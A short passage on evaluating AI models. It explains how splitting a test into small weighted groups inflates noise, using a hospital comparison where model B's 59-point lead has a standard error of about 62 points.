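The most practical objection is that dividing a test into small groups makes the results noisy, and large weights magnify the noise. Jackson and colleagues warn against using their 600 public questions to compare domains, since there are only 14 questions on average for each of the 42 topics. In the hospital example, model B led by 59 points before the check, but with 100 questions of each kind the standard error of that lead is about 62 points, so it could easily be luck. With 1,000 questions of each kind, the standard error would fall to about 20 points, and a 59-point lead would be fairly convincing.

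More than two-thirds of the uncertainty in that example comes from the settled, particular questions, because they have the largest weight. A hospital that can add only a few hundred questions should therefore make most of them settled and particular.
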